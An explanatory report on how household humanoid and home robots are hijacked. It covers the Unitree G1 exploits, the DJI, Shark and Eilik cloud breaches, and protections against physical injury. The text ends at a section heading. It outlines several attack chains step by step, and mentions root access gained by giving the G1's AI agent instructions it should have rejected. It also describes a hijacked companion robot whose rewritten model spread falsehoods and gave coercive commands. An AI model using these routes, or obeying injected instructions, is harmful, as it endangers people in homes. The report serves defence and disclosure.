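# Cybersecurity of household humanoid robots: how they are hijacked and what could stop a hijacked one from hurting people

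## What a household humanoid is made of, and what it means to hijack one

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and, in most designs, two legs. This shape lets it use doors, stairs, tools and kitchens made for people. Industrial robots usually repeat one job behind a fence, but the makers of general-purpose humanoids want a single machine to learn many jobs and work among people, and some now intend to sell it to households. Such a robot has cameras, microphones, radios, an AI model and a link to its maker's servers. It also has motors that can in some cases lift an adult's weight, so a failure of its computer security could lead to physical injury.

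A robot is *hijacked* when someone other than its owner or authorised operator decides its movements. This can happen without a computer. If a teenager shouts an order through an open window and the robot obeys, the teenager has briefly hijacked it. A burglar who only watches a living room through the robot's cameras has broken its security but hasn't hijacked it.

### One request, from voice to motor

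NEO is a humanoid made for homes by the Norwegian-American company 1X. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, it is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154 pounds. It has four microphones, two cameras, an onboard AI computer, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. The software inside such a robot is better documented for the G1, a smaller humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and mapped its software while it ran.

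Microphones turn the spoken request into digital audio, and a speech program turns the audio into text. On the G1, a voice program runs continuously and a chat program keeps a connection open to an outside server, so the words may leave the building before the robot moves. Someone else can insert a request by speaking or playing a recording. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies that bear on humanoid security, describes experiments in which researchers slipped commands past voice authentication at pitches people cannot hear, or hid them inside harmless-sounding audio. Someone who controls the server or the connection to it can change the words of the request.

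The robot also needs pictures of the room to find the cup. Printed patterns can make an image program misread what is in front of the camera, and Surve and colleagues trace research on such patterns from laboratory demonstrations to real-world feasibility studies.

Text and pictures then go into an AI model, often a vision-language-action model, which outputs intended movements, such as a path to the table and a position for the hand. Someone who tampered with the model's training examples months earlier could have left a *backdoor* in it, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker who can replace files on the robot can also swap the whole model.

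The *locomotion computer* is the onboard computer that turns intended movements into motor commands and keeps the body upright while the arm reaches. The G1 has 43 degrees of freedom, or separate joint movements, to coordinate. Mayoral-Vilches found that its main motion program used nearly one and a half processor cores, more than any other program. The locomotion computer is the most useful entry point for an attacker who wants to make the robot move, because a command that enters here skips the microphones, the cameras and the AI model. If the maker has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, that training has no effect, because the request never reaches the model.

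The last components are the motor drives, circuits that feed each motor the current it needs for a given torque, or turning force. They commonly store their own small programs and settings, such as a maximum current. Anyone who alters those settings changes how the drives carry out every command from the robot's higher layers.

Messages carry the request from one program to the next, often through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework for connecting a robot's programs. A program that can join the exchange can send its own messages. About a third of the studies Surve and colleagues reviewed deal with this layer, and researchers have injected unauthorised commands through it.

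*Teleoperation* is control of the robot by a person at a distance, and 1X sells it as a feature. If NEO has not learned a chore, the owner can book a company "expert" to guide it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes one of the first press trials, in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator while a person in a virtual-reality headset steered every movement. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world. A hijacker therefore doesn't need to build a remote control system, because the maker already has, and only permission separates the expert from an intruder. The owner must schedule the session and then admit the expert by voice or phone, and light rings on NEO's head change colour while the expert is connected. These are sensible protections against a nosy employee, but they work against someone who controls the robot's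 own computer only if that computer cannot grant the permission and set the lights by itself.

### The ways in

The path of the cup request shows where an attacker could interfere. An attacker can reach those points in a household humanoid by at least nine routes.

| Way in | Ordinary purpose | Where the attacker can be | What it may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth | First set-up, accessories | In the street or the next flat | The set-up program on the main computer |
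| Home network | Link to the router and phone | On the same Wi-Fi, perhaps through another infected device | Messages between the robot's programs |
| Maker's cloud | Accounts, conversation, status reports | Anywhere | Whatever the maker can command, possibly on every robot |
| Phone app | Scheduling, monitoring, piloting | Anywhere, with the owner's login | Whatever the owner can command |
| Teleoperation | Help with unfamiliar chores | Anywhere, with an operator's access | Cameras and limbs, live |
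| Over-the-air updates (new software sent through a network) | Repairs and new skills | Anywhere, with control of the update system | Potentially any program on the robot |
| Physical ports | Maintenance | In the room, or at a repair shop or reseller | Storage and start-up software |
| Speech and images | Everyday use | Within earshot or view | The AI model |
| Training data | Teaching the model | Anywhere, long before delivery | The AI model |

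The routes differ most in how many robots an attacker can reach, from one robot with a screwdriver to possibly every robot that depends on the maker's cloud. Physical proximity still matters more than it does with office computers. Surve and colleagues describe humanoids as assets without a perimeter, because they work outside secured buildings and strangers can walk up to them. In a home, guests, cleaners, children and eventually second-hand buyers can also get close to the robot. On the G1, a cover on the chest opens directly onto the main circuit board.

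Closing most of the routes into the robot would take something away from the buyer. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, so the update channel is part of what a customer pays for. NEO also has a 5G radio, which can connect it to outside networks without going through the household's router.

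### Root access, firmware, memory and secure boot

What an intruder can do depends on how much of the robot's computer the initial break-in lets them control. *Root access* is full control of a computer's operating system, including the power to change or switch off any program on it. On a robot, it can let the intruder switch off the program that limits walking speed as easily as any other.

*Firmware* is the software stored in a device to start it and run its hardware. A humanoid's motor drives, cameras and radios may each have their own firmware, separate from the main computer's.

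*Nonvolatile memory* keeps its contents without power. The contents of *read-only memory* (ROM) are permanently fixed at the factory, and one-time programmable memory can be written only once. Flash memory, which holds the G1's main software, can be rewritten many times, so that software can be updated but also tampered with.

*Secure boot* is a start-up check that lets a computer run only software signed by a trusted key. It typically begins with a small program in ROM, which checks the signature on the next program before handing over to it, and so on up to the operating system. The check confirms who signed the software but does not detect flaws in it, so an attacker may still exploit a flaw in properly signed software once it is running.

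### Why protection against accidents is different from protection against people

*Functional safety* is the engineering term for protection against faults, such as a worn sensor, a broken wire, a programming mistake, or a person stepping in the way. *Security* is protection against an adversary, who looks for a weak point and chooses when to attack. The two overlap because a failure of either can end with a robot's arm hitting someone, but they require different reasoning.

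Safety engineering relies on probability. Suppose a robot has two sensors that are each supposed to stop the arm when a person comes near, and each misses one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person about once in a million approaches (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if one program reads both sensors and an intruder rewrites it, neither sensor will stop the arm for as long as the intruder likes. The one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies because the failures are no longer independent.

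Other protections fail for similar reasons. A speed cap stored in rewritable memory prevents clumsy movements only until someone changes it. Many machines have a timer that halts them if commands stop arriving, which helps when a cable breaks but not when an attacker keeps sending commands. Surve and colleagues cite research in which tampering with the firmware and settings of industrial robot controllers undid fundamental safety properties. Mayoral-Vilches notes that similar hands-on work uncovered hidden access in firmware and ways to bypass authentication that abstract modelling would have missed.

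An attacker can also turn a protective feature against the household. An *emergency stop* immediately brings a machine to a safe state, usually by cutting power to its motors or braking them. If an attacker triggers a false alarm while a two-legged robot is halfway down a staircase, the robot may fall and hurt someone.

Some of NEO's published protections would withstand a hijacking better than others. Its body has a soft polymer lattice, and its joints have covers that keep fingers from getting caught. A remote intruder cannot change either. The owner can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks cooking at first. These are *behavioural limits*, rules on what the robot may do, and how well they hold up against an attacker depends on where the rules are stored and which computer enforces them. One answer is a *safety controller*, a separate, simple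 computer that can limit or stop the robot whatever commands the main computer sends. It helps against a hijacker to the extent that the hijacker cannot reach it too.

### How many humanoids there are, and who uses them

Very few humanoid robots work in homes so far. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Other counts were higher. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reported 16,000 installations, and IDC estimated about 18,000 shipments, as reported in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

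Shipments have grown quickly since then by every count, but the counts differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Tao and Zhang (2026) reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry committee claimed over 40,000 for China alone. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Unitree, for example, objects when analysts count wheeled machines with humanlike torsos. By December, Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 shipments for the first nine months of the year, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

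Of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, according to Counterpoint figures reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). That leaves under 3%, or about 600 robots, for all other uses, including homes.

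The household market consists mainly of orders and trials. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, with first US deliveries planned for 2026. The American company Figure tested its robot on chores in 30 unfamiliar homes and reported that it finished the whole task in 56% of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the result as a research milestone that has not been independently peer reviewed. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a much larger market, with shipments passing 510,000 by 2030. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this expected growth is why security should be examined now, because the habits makers form during small trials will be hard to change at scale.

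### The injury record, and three questions for every case

As of September 2025, there was no public record of a hijacked humanoid injuring anyone. Surve and colleagues wrote that year that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had targeted humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the statement that September, adding that people were building security frameworks without real incidents to test them on. A hijacking that hurt someone would surely have counted as major. But the statement is now old for such a young market. By Counterpoint's figures, makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The lack of recorded attacks is also weak evidence about what will happen in homes, because it comes from a few thousand machines used mostly on stages, in laboratories and in public halls.

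The risk has to be judged largely from demonstrations, breaches of other connected machines and attacks on industrial equipment. These cases differ widely, but they can be compared by asking the same three questions about each.

1. **How did the attacker get in?** The answer includes how close the attacker had to be, and whether the same flaw opened one robot or thousands.
2. **What could the attacker command?** Watching through a camera, choosing from a menu of ready-made movements and setting the torque of each motor are very different powers.
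3. **What still stood between the command and a person?** It might be a separate controller, a body too weak to do much damage, a stop button within reach, or only the fact that nobody was standing there.

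## The takeovers of the Unitree G1

No humanoid on sale has a better-documented history of takeovers than the G1. Its maker, Unitree, was founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2016. The robot costs about $20,000, so a laboratory can afford to buy one and try to break in. Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Other makers' humanoids may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for. The problem also predates Unitree's humanoids. In 2018, Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni assessed Pepper, a wheeled humanoid used to greet customers, and found flaws that let an attacker take control of it.

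### UniPwn: one key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to gain root access to a G1 over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum said it appeared to be the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

To join a household's Wi-Fi, a new Unitree robot receives the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The robot encrypted this exchange, but Unitree had built the same key into every unit, so extracting it from one robot was enough to defeat the encryption on all of them. Makris had already posted the key on X in July. The robot also required a login, but this was a fixed word that was the same on every unit.

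A stranger could therefore change the Wi-Fi settings. The set-up program inserted the network name and password, unchecked, into a command that ran with root access. An attacker who entered an instruction in place of the password could make the robot carry it out with full control of its computer.

The flaw affected Unitree's robot dogs as well as its humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, traces all Unitree models to a shared codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2 robot dog. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of hackers that helped publicise the flaw, lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as vulnerable. Testing covered G1 firmware up to version 1.4.4, and every version current on the day of disclosure had the flaw.

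Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only restarted the robot. Even that could hurt someone standing close by, because the two-legged robot needs a running program to keep its balance. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide a program in the robot's start-up routine that would send out data and block firmware updates without the owner's knowledge. An infected robot might then never receive a fix for the flaw. AHA! also described a hypothetical attack in which someone seizes a police robot during a hostage situation or a bomb disposal.

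AHA! estimated the severity at 7.3 out of 10. The scale it used measures damage to data and to a system's operation but not injury to people, so a flaw in a walking robot can get the same score as a flaw in an office printer.

### What Alias Robotics measured

Also in September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches published the teardown of the G1 for Alias Robotics, the robot-security company he founded. His team copied the robot's complete file system, studied its programs, worked on the encryption and watched the network traffic while the robot ran. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) combined the results with the Bluetooth findings.

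Despite the takeovers, the team called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. Unitree had protected the robot's configuration files with two layers of its own encryption, which many makers don't attempt. But the outer layer used one key for the whole fleet, and the team broke it completely. They only partly broke the inner layer. The robot's internal messages had no encryption, so a device on the same local network could receive data from the microphones, the front camera and the laser scanner that maps the room.

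The most widely reported finding concerned *telemetry*, the status data that a device sends to its maker. Within five seconds of starting up, the G1 connected to two outside servers. On 9 September the team recorded the outgoing data for ten minutes, intercepting it inside the robot just before encryption. Every five minutes, without any notice to the operator, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing the battery's condition, the body's tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services and the load on the computer.

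It is less certain whether the robot also sent sound and pictures out of the building. In his full report, Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. In the joint brief, he and his colleagues are more cautious. They found programs that capture sound and video and software for streaming video to a cloud, but acknowledge that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that the robot used these channels for surveillance.

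The brief's traffic figures don't show whether the robot was filming anyone for its maker. The brief reports about 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. If the higher rate lasted for the whole ten minutes, the robot sent about 77 megabytes to that server (1.03 × 600 ÷ 8). Three status reports come to less than 15 kilobytes. The brief does not explain the difference, which could be video, software downloads, a short burst mistaken for a steady rate, or a measuring error. The figures are a good reason to repeat the measurement for longer.

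The team also tested whether a G1 could serve as a base for attacks on other computers. They installed an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out hacking tasks by itself, on the robot's processor. It listed the robot's live connections, looked for weaknesses and prepared to attack Unitree's servers. A server refused its anonymous login attempt. The agent had also prepared logins with the robot's certificates, but the team held these back for ethical reasons. The test did not demonstrate a successful attack on another device, but it showed that a hijacked G1 can carry attack tools into the network it has joined, which in a home may include door locks and cameras.

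Alias Robotics developed the agent, so it has an interest in the brief's conclusion that humanoids need AI-driven defences of the same kind. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendation, but it doesn't affect the measured figures, which another laboratory could check with its own G1.

### Scoring robots without breaking into them

A month before UniPwn, Surve and colleagues had tried to measure humanoid security more generally. From the 89 studies in their review, they listed 39 attacks and 35 defences across seven layers, from the hardware to the robot's interactions with people. They matched every defence to every attack in a grid and gave more weight to riskier attacks. A robot's score reflects how well its defences cover the attacks. Pepper, the G1 EDU (the edition for laboratories and schools) and Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, scored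 between 39.9% and 79.5%.

Surve and colleagues then used Monte Carlo analysis, varying the inputs at random many times to see how stable the scores were. This can show whether a result depends too heavily on the chosen weights, but it can't reveal flaws missing from the list or defences in the robot that don't work.

Mayoral-Vilches objects that most of the 89 studies cover isolated tricks, such as blinding a camera or misleading a laser scanner, and few cover the complete takeover of a robot on the market.

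Any average can also obscure how serious a single attack is. A robot that blocks 38 of 39 equally weighted attacks scores 97%, but if the remaining attack gives root access over Bluetooth, the attacker needs nothing else. The percentage can help a maker decide what to work on next, but a buyer would be wrong to read it as the chance of being safe.

The Alias brief has a similar problem. Its comparison of security features credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, although the same authors describe two keys that Unitree built into the entire fleet.

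The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed robot flaws in December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), it held 255 records specific to robots. Attackers could use 167 of those flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user, and the group could confirm a fix for only 127. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though this was its own analysis and not a count of attacks. The database is also biased towards cheap robots, since researchers can only report flaws in machines they can get.

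### UniBLEed: a key in the cloud

Olivier Laflamme, who had already broken into a Unitree robot dog, spent about three months on the G1 and published the result, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), UniBLEed affects the G1 EDU with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and Laflamme reproduced it on four robots.

That range begins just above the last G1 version in the UniPwn tests. Unitree had probably changed its Bluetooth protection in between, because the robots Laflamme attacked no longer shared one key that any owner could extract and use on every other robot. A nearby device could request a robot's key, but the robot sent it encrypted, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. This design was better than the one UniPwn had defeated, but its security depended on the servers decrypting a key only for the robot's owner.

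Laflamme found two ways to gain root access to the locomotion computer. One required a connection to the robot's local network, which an infected computer on the same home Wi-Fi might provide. The robot's chat program accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it stored them, so an attacker could place a file where another program would run it with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates this flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and confirms that the attacker needs no login.

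The other attack, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) records, began over Bluetooth and worked in five stages:

1. A device near the robot requested the locked key. The robot supplied it without Bluetooth pairing, the step in which two devices normally agree to trust each other.
2. Laflamme passed the locked key to Unitree's cloud from an ordinary account. The cloud opened it without checking that the account owned the robot.
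3. With the key, he could log in to the robot over Bluetooth and change its Wi-Fi settings. Another flaw let him move the robot onto a network he controlled.
4. From there he used the file-upload flaw to learn where the Bluetooth program sat in the computer's memory.
5. He then sent that program more data than it had reserved space for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory and made the program run his instructions with root access.

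In the second stage, the cloud checked that Laflamme had an account but not that the robot was his, so he could get access to any robot he named. The account was free, so needing one barely slowed him down.

Laflamme had to combine more flaws for UniBLEed than UniPwn needed, some in the robot and some in the cloud, but none was unusual. Paganini (2026) observes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that memory overflows of this kind are decades older than humanoid robots.

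Laflamme's title claimed root access to any G1 within Bluetooth range. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the flaws have been confirmed only in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1.

### From root access to an injury

In a passage that Paganini quotes, Laflamme said an intruder with this access could spy through the cameras and microphones, make the robot speak, replace its image-recognition models, alter how it moves, or "disable collision detection and other safety checks". Laflamme put the robot's weight at about 90 lb (41 kg) and warned about it running into a child.

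He demonstrated root access, but Paganini, Xakep and The Hacker News describe no test in which he switched off collision detection or drove the robot into anything. The physical harm is therefore an inference, though a strong one. According to Xakep, the computer he took over controls the motors as well as the camera and speakers. If collision detection is a program on that computer, an intruder with root access can stop it. Collision detection would keep working only if it ran on a safety controller that the locomotion computer could not change.

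The published accounts of UniPwn and UniBLEed mention no such device. Without one, the only protections against a hijacker's command are the motors' limited strength, the battery's limited charge, and a person's ability to move away. An adult can usually step away from a robot that starts to behave strangely, but a toddler or someone asleep in the same room may not be able to.

An attacker who wants to injure a particular person needs more than root access, because the robot also has to stay upright and find its target. The G1's built-in walking programs already handle much of the work of staying upright, and the robot accepts commands from a phone app, so an intruder could reuse this software instead of writing new programs. A live camera feed would make the target easier to find. No published test on the G1 has combined all of these steps, so how reliably an attacker could do it is unknown.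 A clumsy attack needs much less, because a heavy robot that falls over beside someone can hurt them without any aim.

### Spread from robot to robot

A flaw is *wormable* if one infected device can infect others without human help. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable, and the word fitted the design because every vulnerable robot had a Bluetooth radio and accepted the same key. AHA! added that an attacker could walk an infected robot towards new victims. However, the published demonstration restarted one robot and did not infect others.

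Laflamme tested the spread with two G1s in one room. After he compromised one, it could attack the other automatically. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that the infection can then pass to the next G1 in range and continue indefinitely. A test with two robots can establish that one transfer works, but not how often transfers fail, how well they work through a wall, or what happens when the next robot runs different firmware.

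An outbreak keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Few homes have a humanoid, and fewer have one within Bluetooth range of another. A warehouse, laboratory or showroom could have dozens. UniPwn also affected Unitree's robot dogs, which gave it more potential targets.

In Laflamme's demonstration, the attacker needed each new robot's key and got it from the cloud. Unitree could therefore stop the spread by changing its own servers, without owners having to do anything. UniPwn's spread could not be stopped at any central point, because each robot already held everything an attacker needed to enter the next.

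### Unitree's responses and the state of the repairs

Unitree's treatment of the researchers varied widely in 2025 and 2026. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente hackeados*, reports that the company answered the Alias team once and then stopped. Makris and Finisterre had a similar experience. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes a company trying to regain researchers' trust. He and a colleague reported two flaws in the Go2 robot dog, on 30 October and 3 November 2025. He found the security team prompt and respectful but badly short of staff. Later in November, Unitree opened an official programme for reporting flaws.

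| Finding | When Unitree heard of it | What Unitree did | What is known about the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | Indicated in July that a fix might take years, then stopped replying; announced on 29 September that most fixes were complete | AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not removed the flaw |
| Alias Robotics assessment | Before publication in September 2025 | Replied once; its 29 September statement mentioned "network-related issues" | The statement gave no details about telemetry |
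| Go2 flaws | 30 October and 3 November 2025 | Had answered the first inquiry the next day; issued a patch in February 2026 | Laflamme expected one flaw to remain in the EDU edition |
| UniBLEed | About May 2026 | Added the ownership check in July; paid a bounty in August | Laflamme says the check breaks his Bluetooth route; the firmware repair is unverified |

The ownership check closed the easiest route. An attacker now needs access to an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. A previous owner who kept a key, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, could still take over the robot. The check also does not stop the attack from the local network, which does not need the cloud.

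Owners need new firmware to remove the flaws in the robot itself. On 28 August The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version. On 2 September Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was unclear whether customers could get them. In December Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not tested it, and no independent confirmation has appeared. The update is worth installing on a G1 EDU, but this evidence alone is not enough to treat the robot as repaired.

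The reports also give different figures for the bounty. Paganini quotes Laflamme's timeline, in which Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the local-network attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700 for all the work, without a breakdown. The itemised $5,000 is the better figure for these two findings. The other $1,700 may be a later payment or a reward for related flaws.

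INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that Unitree protected its firmware updates with key material an attacker could obtain, apparently on every model it sold in February 2026. The attacker could then alter an update, and a robot might accept it. At that time, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update into Unitree's delivery system.

Patches may not fully secure the EDU edition, whose buyers pay for the freedom to program the robot. One flaw in the Go2 will probably remain, and Laflamme attributes it to the nature of the EDU product. Locking root access would have drawbacks as well as benefits, since it could keep owners out of their own robots. Laflamme himself had used UniPwn to get into his Go2. Congress was aware of UniPwn by 25 September 2025, according to AHA!'s timeline, and an import ban later followed findings of this kind.

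The Bluetooth attacks all required a device near the robot. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao said that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also reported gaining root access through the robot's AI agent by giving it instructions that it should have rejected. If the cloud claim is right, an attacker could have taken over a household G1 from another country.

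## Home robots taken over through the maker's cloud

The cloud flaw that Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in the G1 would have worked at any distance because of how most home robots connect to the internet. A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the house, so the robot contacts its maker's cloud servers and keeps that connection open. The owner's phone app contacts the same servers, which forward commands to the robot even when the owner is away from home. An attacker who can get the servers to forward a command doesn't have to get past the router. The same servers are also connected to the maker's other robots.

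Humanoids are still too rare in homes to have much of a record of such breaches, but vacuums and toy robots have one.

### DJI: 7,000 vacuums for one login

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. It was a Romo, which costs around $2,000 and comes from the Chinese drone maker DJI. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his *token*, a piece of data that proves a user's identity to a server, and used it in his own app.

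Nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded to the app. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that every three seconds the app collected serial numbers from thousands of them, along with their cleaning routes, battery levels and the obstacles they had encountered. Azdoufal could open their live camera feeds, switch on their microphones and put together floor plans of the homes. Each robot's approximate location could also be worked out from its internet address.

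There is less evidence that he could drive the robots. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's story, says he could control them remotely and had tested his access with a friend. DJI admitted only to a "theoretical potential for unauthorized access to live video". The reports don't describe him driving a stranger's vacuum, so 7,000 is best read as the number of robots that responded to him.

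The error was in DJI's *message broker*, the server that passes messages between robots and apps. A broker sorts messages into channels, and each robot should have channels that only its owner can use. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI's broker had no access controls on individual channels, so any device with a valid login could read the other robots' messages.

DJI told Popular Science that it had found the flaw itself in late January and installed two patches automatically, on 8 and 10 February. PC Gamer says the patch came within days of Azdoufal and The Verge contacting the company. Some problems remained after the patches, including a way to watch a robot's video without its security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Azdoufal reportedly received a $30,000 reward, though DJI did not make clear which discovery it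 was for.

The US government later cited the incident in a decision to restrict foreign-made robots. The figure of as many as 7,000 robots covers all 24 countries, though National Law Review describes them as "operating inside American homes".

Azdoufal reported what he found, but in 2024 hackers used flaws in vacuums from another maker, Ecovacs, to spy on the owners, shout slurs at them and harass their dogs, according to PC Gamer. The hackers had no obvious way to profit from this, so a home robot may attract intruders even where there is nothing to steal.

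### Shark: one vacuum's identity for a whole region

A researcher known as tokay0 found a similar error, with more serious consequences, in vacuums from the American company SharkNinja. SharkNinja runs its robots' cloud on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and each vacuum connects to it using a *certificate*, a digital identity document. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, SharkNinja had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum. Someone who copied one could read messages from the whole fleet and send commands to any Shark vacuum in the same AWS region, the area that a group of Amazon's data centres serves.

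A program on each vacuum then ran those commands with root access. DJI's flaw let an intruder use the functions built for owners, whereas SharkNinja's let an intruder run new instructions on the robot's computer. That intruder could watch the live camera feed, copy the saved map of the home and read the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted.

To copy a certificate, an attacker first needed a compatible vacuum and access to an internal connection meant for engineers. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* argues that this significantly raised the barrier, and it did rule out casual intruders. But the attacker could buy the vacuum in a shop, had to open it only once per region, and could then carry out the rest of the attack from anywhere.

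tokay0 attacked only two vacuums, both his own. He used the first one's certificate to take control of the second, a different model, and watched a live picture from its camera. To estimate how many others might be exposed, he monitored one AWS region for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of them, or 44%, replied to a test message in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. He did not hack those vacuums, and a reply does not prove that an attack would have worked. But even if it would have worked on only a tenth of them, an attacker could have taken over about 67,000 vacuums, nearly ten times the number that answered Azdoufal.

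SharkNinja was slow to fix the flaw. tokay0 says he reported it on 1 March and that the company played down its severity. On 3 July SharkNinja promised to finish the repair by 10 July, but it missed that date. tokay0 published his findings in mid-July, and SharkNinja fixed the flaw days later, on 20 July, twenty weeks after his first report. Owners did not have to install anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

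Remote attackers who can't reach a humanoid directly might still reach it through a hijacked vacuum or another connected device in the same house. One of Laflamme's two attacks on the G1 EDU needs no login, only a device on the robot's local network, such as a vacuum on the same home Wi-Fi. An attacker in another country could in principle take over the vacuum through its maker's cloud and then use it to attack the humanoid, though the published accounts of the two flaws describe no test of this combination.

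### Energize Lab: a robot whose AI model runs elsewhere

The Chinese company Energize Lab makes Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized companion robots that sell for about $140. Azdoufal bought one in 2026 and examined its app. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the robot sends whatever its owner says to servers in Beijing. Software there transcribes the speech, and a language model writes an answer. The server returns the answer as a synthetic voice, so anyone who controls the servers controls what the robot says.

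Some of the servers required no login. Azdoufal could switch a robot to a different AI model, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions that set its personality. The model-switching flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in its official record.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a test with a reporter from The Verge, who bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then altered the robot's memory and the way its model responded. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, falsely reported a fatal crash involving the reporter's parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

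The model's training blocked some harmful answers but not others. Such training is a poor defence against an intruder who can replace the model.

Azdoufal said that an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once, but the reported tests changed only individual robots. Cybernews reports that between 61,500 and 68,000 robots were active within the past year. It says he could read about 8.3 million conversations, while TechSpot says 13 million. Both report more than 31,000 profiles of children.

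Other intruders had already broken into a server that Energize Lab shared with two organisations in Pakistan, and had installed malicious software on it in March 2026. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but found no evidence that they had done so. Replacing the firmware could have let them move from the server into the robots.

The Verge emailed the company at ten addresses but got no substantive answer. According to TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, the company later apologised and said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies remotely and suspended the robots' long-term memory.

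The reported changes affected speech and memory, so they were not hijackings in the sense of controlling a robot's movements. But if a humanoid's maker ran its vision-language-action model on the company's servers, someone who replaced the model could control the robot's arms. NEO has an AI computer on board, which reduces its dependence on outside servers, but 1X still delivers new abilities through software updates.

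### The check that was missing

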